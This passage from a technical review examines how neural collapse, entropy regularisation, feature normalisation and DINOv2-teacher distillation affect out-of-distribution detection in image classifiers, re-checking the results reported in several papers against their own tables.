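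The encoder's loss includes a reward for entropy. Collapse drives the entropy of continuous features towards minus infinity, because all the probability gathers at a few points. Harun and colleagues estimate entropy from the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in a batch of $N$ images. With vectors $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_n$ scaled to length 1, they add $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ to the cross-entropy loss, where

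$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar{\mathbf{z}}_n - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_i \rVert.$$

In a batch of 512 images from a hundred classes, nearly every image has at least one other from its class. If images of the same class share one point, their nearest-neighbour distances are zero and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is infinite. Halving all the nearest-neighbour distances raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which adds about 0.035 to the total loss at the chosen weight, $\alpha = 0.05$.

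This term also provides a rough test of the bottleneck explanation. If the features contain a small, fixed amount of noise, as in the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, $H(z \mid x)$ is constant, so $I(z;x) = H(z) - H(z \mid x)$ rises and falls with $H(z)$. Rewarding entropy is then the same as applying the bottleneck penalty with its sign reversed.

Harun and colleagues set the weights of the projector's two layers to the equal-angle arrangement of neural collapse, froze them, and scaled the projector's output to length 1. The main recipe and its variants used the same training images, so the design controls the training data far better than the 2024 experiments did. However, it changes the architecture, and the main recipe also replaces batch normalisation in the encoder.

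In a 17-layer VGG trained on ImageNet-100, the projector had an average FPR95 of 65.1% over eight foreign datasets, compared with 87.6% for the encoder and 94.9% for an ordinary VGG. But linear probes trained to classify those datasets did better on the encoder's features, with an average error of 41.9%, compared with 66.4% on the projector's. Two ResNets and two vision transformers showed the same pattern.

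### How much of the gain comes from collapse?

Harun and colleagues measured correlations across the layers of the VGG, using four foreign datasets. Stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer to new classes (−0.60). Because these correlations compare layers rather than interventions, they may reflect other differences between layers. Layers that collapse more are also closer to the output, and the energy score used for detection depends on class scores. An inner layer has no class scores of its own, so its result presumably comes from a classifier fitted to its features, which may be worse for reasons unrelated to collapse.

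Before computing the correlations, Harun and colleagues also rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer had 0 and the worst had 1. A dataset on which all layers fail almost equally therefore has the same weight as one on which they differ greatly. For example, the projector missed 99.0% of the photographs of aircraft and the encoder missed 99.7%.

The separate changes to the VGG recipe are better evidence of a causal effect. The table gives the projector's FPR95 and its collapse measure, $\operatorname{Tr}(\boldsymbol\Sigma_W\boldsymbol\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, which is lower when the classes are tighter.

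| Change to the recipe | Collapse measure | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen output layer as well | 0.09 | 69.5 |
| No entropy term | 0.26 | 67.5 |
| Wider projector | 0.32 | 69.7 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4 |
| None | 0.39 | 65.1 |
| Double the entropy weight | 0.43 | 65.9 |
| Squared-error loss | 0.47 | 71.8 |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0 |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.58 | 68.9 |

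FPR95 does not rise steadily down the table, as it should if tighter classes caused better detection. The correlation between the two columns is 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer projector. Every change made detection worse, whether it tightened the classes or loosened them, perhaps because Harun and colleagues had settled on the recipe that worked best on these datasets. Freezing the projector tightened the classes and cut FPR95 by 8.9 points, which supports their account, but freezing the output layer contradicts it, because that gave by far the strongest collapse and worse detection.

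The result for the entropy term agrees with the result for the frozen output layer. The term loosened the classes in the encoder, raising the collapse measure from 1.31 to 2.18, and the encoder's FPR95 fell slightly, from 90.8% to 87.6%. The bottleneck explanation predicts this improvement for a layer that keeps more information, but it is only three points and could come from differences between training runs. In the smallest vision transformer, the full recipe lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the collapse measure rose slightly, from 2.47 to 2.75.

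Of the eight foreign datasets, ImageNet-R comes closest to a nuisance shift. It contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, some of which are probably among the hundred training classes. The VGG's projector missed 60.9% of its images and the encoder missed 67.2%, a gap of 6 points, compared with an average of 22 points over all eight datasets. The gap on ImageNet-R was between 3 and 8 points in all five architectures. Strong collapse therefore seems to help less when the shift is mainly in style, although ImageNet-R also includes classes absent from training.

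The energy score cannot detect a shift that moves the features only in the residual subspace, which limits what these results show about the hospital's new scanner.

### Scaling features to a fixed length

Harun and colleagues took the idea of scaling features to length 1 from Haas, Yolland and Rabus, who reported in 2023 that scaling the penultimate features this way makes them collapse earlier in training and improves out-of-distribution detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead describes the finding as evidence that collapse harms detection and that scaling partly reduces that harm. The title of the 2023 paper, which begins *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supports the first description.

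The scaling probably encourages collapse because the network can no longer lower the loss by simply lengthening a training image's feature vector to become more confident. Only the vector's direction then counts, so the network has to turn it towards the weights of the correct class.

In the VGG experiments, scaling reduced the projector's FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%. About two thirds of this gain came from flower photographs, where FPR95 fell from 62.4% to 42.4%. On ImageNet-R, scaling made detection 3 points worse. Scaling also removes any information in the length of the projector's output, so even a consistent gain would not show that collapse caused it.

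### Training with a DINOv2 teacher

The remedy in *Beyond the Class Subspace* works in the opposite direction, by pushing the network to represent more than the classes. A frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher, computes a feature vector $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})$ for each training image. The method subtracts the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ of these vectors and removes the directions that separate the teacher's class means:

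$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{dom}}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{P}_{\text{cls}})(\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) - \boldsymbol\mu),$$

where $\mathbf{P}_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto those directions. The classifier, or student, learns the labels as usual, and a small extra network $h$ has to predict this remainder from the student's penultimate features $\mathbf{z}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(\mathbf{z}),\, \mathbf{u}_{\text{dom}}(\mathbf{x}))\big], \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

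After training, the user discards the teacher and $h$, so the detector costs nothing extra to run.

In the hospital example, what remains after subtracting the mean would describe differences between films with the same diagnosis, such as the patient's build or position. It would not describe the old scanner, because if every training film has the same grain, the teacher's response to the grain is the same on every film and the subtraction removes it. The student therefore cannot learn directly from the teacher what distinguishes the old scanner from others. The teacher can only make the student respond to more kinds of variation, which may include the new scanner's.

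The researchers report that effective rank rose in 39 of 40 comparisons (eight single-domain datasets with five splits each). They give average cuts in FPR95 for images from other domains of 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 with kNN, though their own table gives 12.3 for kNN. The results for the separate datasets, with and without the teacher, are less uniform:

| Training set | Effective rank | Mahalanobis | kNN |
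|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 0.7 | 13.3 → 2.3 |
| Satellite images | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 1.8 | 31.4 → 4.7 |
| Clothing | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.3 → 2.7 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| Kidney tissue | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.7 → 0.9 | 31.5 → 17.9 |
| Food | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.2 → 35.2 | 62.8 → 50.5 |
| Rocks | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.5 → 33.9 | 60.4 → 40.4 |
| Yoga poses | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 33.9 → 28.3 |
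| Waste | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.5 → 17.9 | 31.8 → 29.2 |

The Mahalanobis columns average 22.5% and 15.6%, so the cut is 6.9 points instead of 11.6. The kNN columns match the published averages. The waste network's rank fell on average, which is consistent with the count of 39 out of 40 only if the rank fell by more than 70 on a single split.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* claims that detection improves in proportion to the gain in rank, and illustrates this with five of the eight datasets, leaving out yoga, food and waste. The yoga network's rank rose tenfold, but its Mahalanobis result became slightly worse. On kidney tissue, kNN's FPR95 nearly halved even though the rank rose by less than 5. Across all eight datasets, the correlation between the gain in rank and the cut in the Mahalanobis FPR95 is about 0.5, which is weak evidence with so few points.

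The teacher also changes much more than collapse, because its targets pass on some of what DINOv2 learned from far more varied images. The student's classification accuracy also rose on rocks (from 66.5% to 74.2%) and food (from 52.9% to 57.8%), two of the datasets where detection improved most. A control would raise the student's rank without a teacher, for example with the entropy term, and measure the same scores.

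### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on labels

Fine-tuning a network that already has rich features gives a cleaner comparison, because the architecture and initial weights stay the same. Fine-tuning on one domain's labels raised the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 on images from other domains from 1.09% to 22.30%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also reports that the effective rank fell and detection tended to get worse during fine-tuning.

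This is good evidence that training on labels can make a network much less sensitive to unfamiliar images, but the pattern across datasets doesn't fit the proposed cause. On colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images and clothing, FPR95 stayed below 5% after fine-tuning, and on colon tissue it improved from 0.35% to 0.06%. On food, waste, yoga poses and rocks, FPR95 rose from 7.2% or less to between 29% and 60%. The first group comes closest to the theory's case of a single, uniform sensor, so it should have lost the most sensitivity.

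As with the ResNet-50s, similarity to the foreign images may play a part, since the damaged networks had all learned from ordinary photographs. Three of them also had fewer than 5,000 training images, so fine-tuning may have fitted their features closely to those few images. Either could explain the loss without a general tendency to discard information about the domain.

Adding the teacher to the fine-tuning of DINOv2 lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The researchers suggest that a student that starts as a copy of its teacher has little to learn from it, but this does not explain why the student failed to keep what the teacher already had. The extra network $h$ may be part of the reason. Like a projection head, it can reconstruct the remainder from faint traces in the features, so the loss can be low even if a distance score cannot use those traces.

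### Why tighter classes and a higher rank can both help

In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, one improved detection by strengthening collapse and the other by resisting it. Both results are possible because detection depends on how far a shift moves the features, $\delta$, relative to the scatter of normal images, $\sigma$, as in the two-dimensional blur example. For Gaussian features along one direction, the AUROC is $\Phi(\delta/(\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are equal, the AUROC is 76%. Halving the scatter or doubling the movement raises it to 92%, while halving both leaves it at 76%.

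Collapse can reduce the scatter, and the teacher can increase the movement. A method that tightens the classes but also removes the network's response to unfamiliar properties may leave detection no better, or make it worse. Supervised contrastive training, which favours tight classes, improved detection on most of Peng and colleagues' test sets. In the single-domain experiments, however, it raised the average FPR95 from 25.6% to 32.0% with the Mahalanobis score and from 35.0% to 44.4% with kNN. The recipes differ in other ways too, so comparing these results does not isolate the effect of the training domain.

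The measures of collapse also differ. The 2025 experiments use one that ignores the residual subspace, while effective rank includes it. A network whose features vary along many residual directions can therefore have tight classes by the first measure and a high effective rank. In the 2025 recipe, the entropy term encourages this variation in the encoder, below the collapsed projector.

The tests also differ. Harun and colleagues trained on a hundred varied classes and used a score that depends on the output layer. Their out-of-distribution images mostly show new classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* trained on 4 to 67 classes from a single domain, gained most with distance scores, and tested on other domains, which also bring new classes. Neither paper isolates a nuisance shift with unchanged labels. Both groups could do so with their existing networks by adding noise or blur to their ordinary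 test images and comparing the scores with those of the clean copies.

### Do the findings hold for other networks and scores?

A wider comparison suggests that the best detector depends on the network's geometry. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets with three kinds of training loss, with and without dropout. They ranked many detection scores on each network and measured eight aspects of neural collapse.

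Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 in Mantel tests, which check whether networks that are close to each other in one respect are also close in another. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the feature distribution did better in less collapsed ones. Collapse seems to help some scores and hurt others, so it is risky to draw a general conclusion from the energy score or Mahalanobis distance alone.

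Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used collapse measurements on training data to predict a shortlist of good detectors for each network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18s. Its best choice came closer to the best available detector than any single fixed score did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. This doesn't prove that collapse determines which detectors work well, because the loss, dataset and architecture vary along with it.

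Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every model. Average detection performance improved with accuracy on normal images up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that reached high accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images.

One part of the study does intervene on the features themselves. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of variation among the training features, given by the columns of $\mathbf{P}$, and replaced each feature vector $\mathbf{h}$ by

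$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol\mu) + \boldsymbol\mu.$$

Removing the small directions improved many scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a version with separate directions for each predicted class worked better. If the small directions carried most of the useful signal, removing them should have made detection worse.

A nuisance shift could give the opposite result. In the two-dimensional example, the projection would keep axis 1 alone and remove the only trace of the blur. That loss would not necessarily worsen the evaluation scores, which are based on the wrong answers among the predictions that a detector accepts. If the detector accepts a blurred film and the classifier still diagnoses it correctly, the result counts as a success, even if the hospital wanted to know that its scanner was failing.
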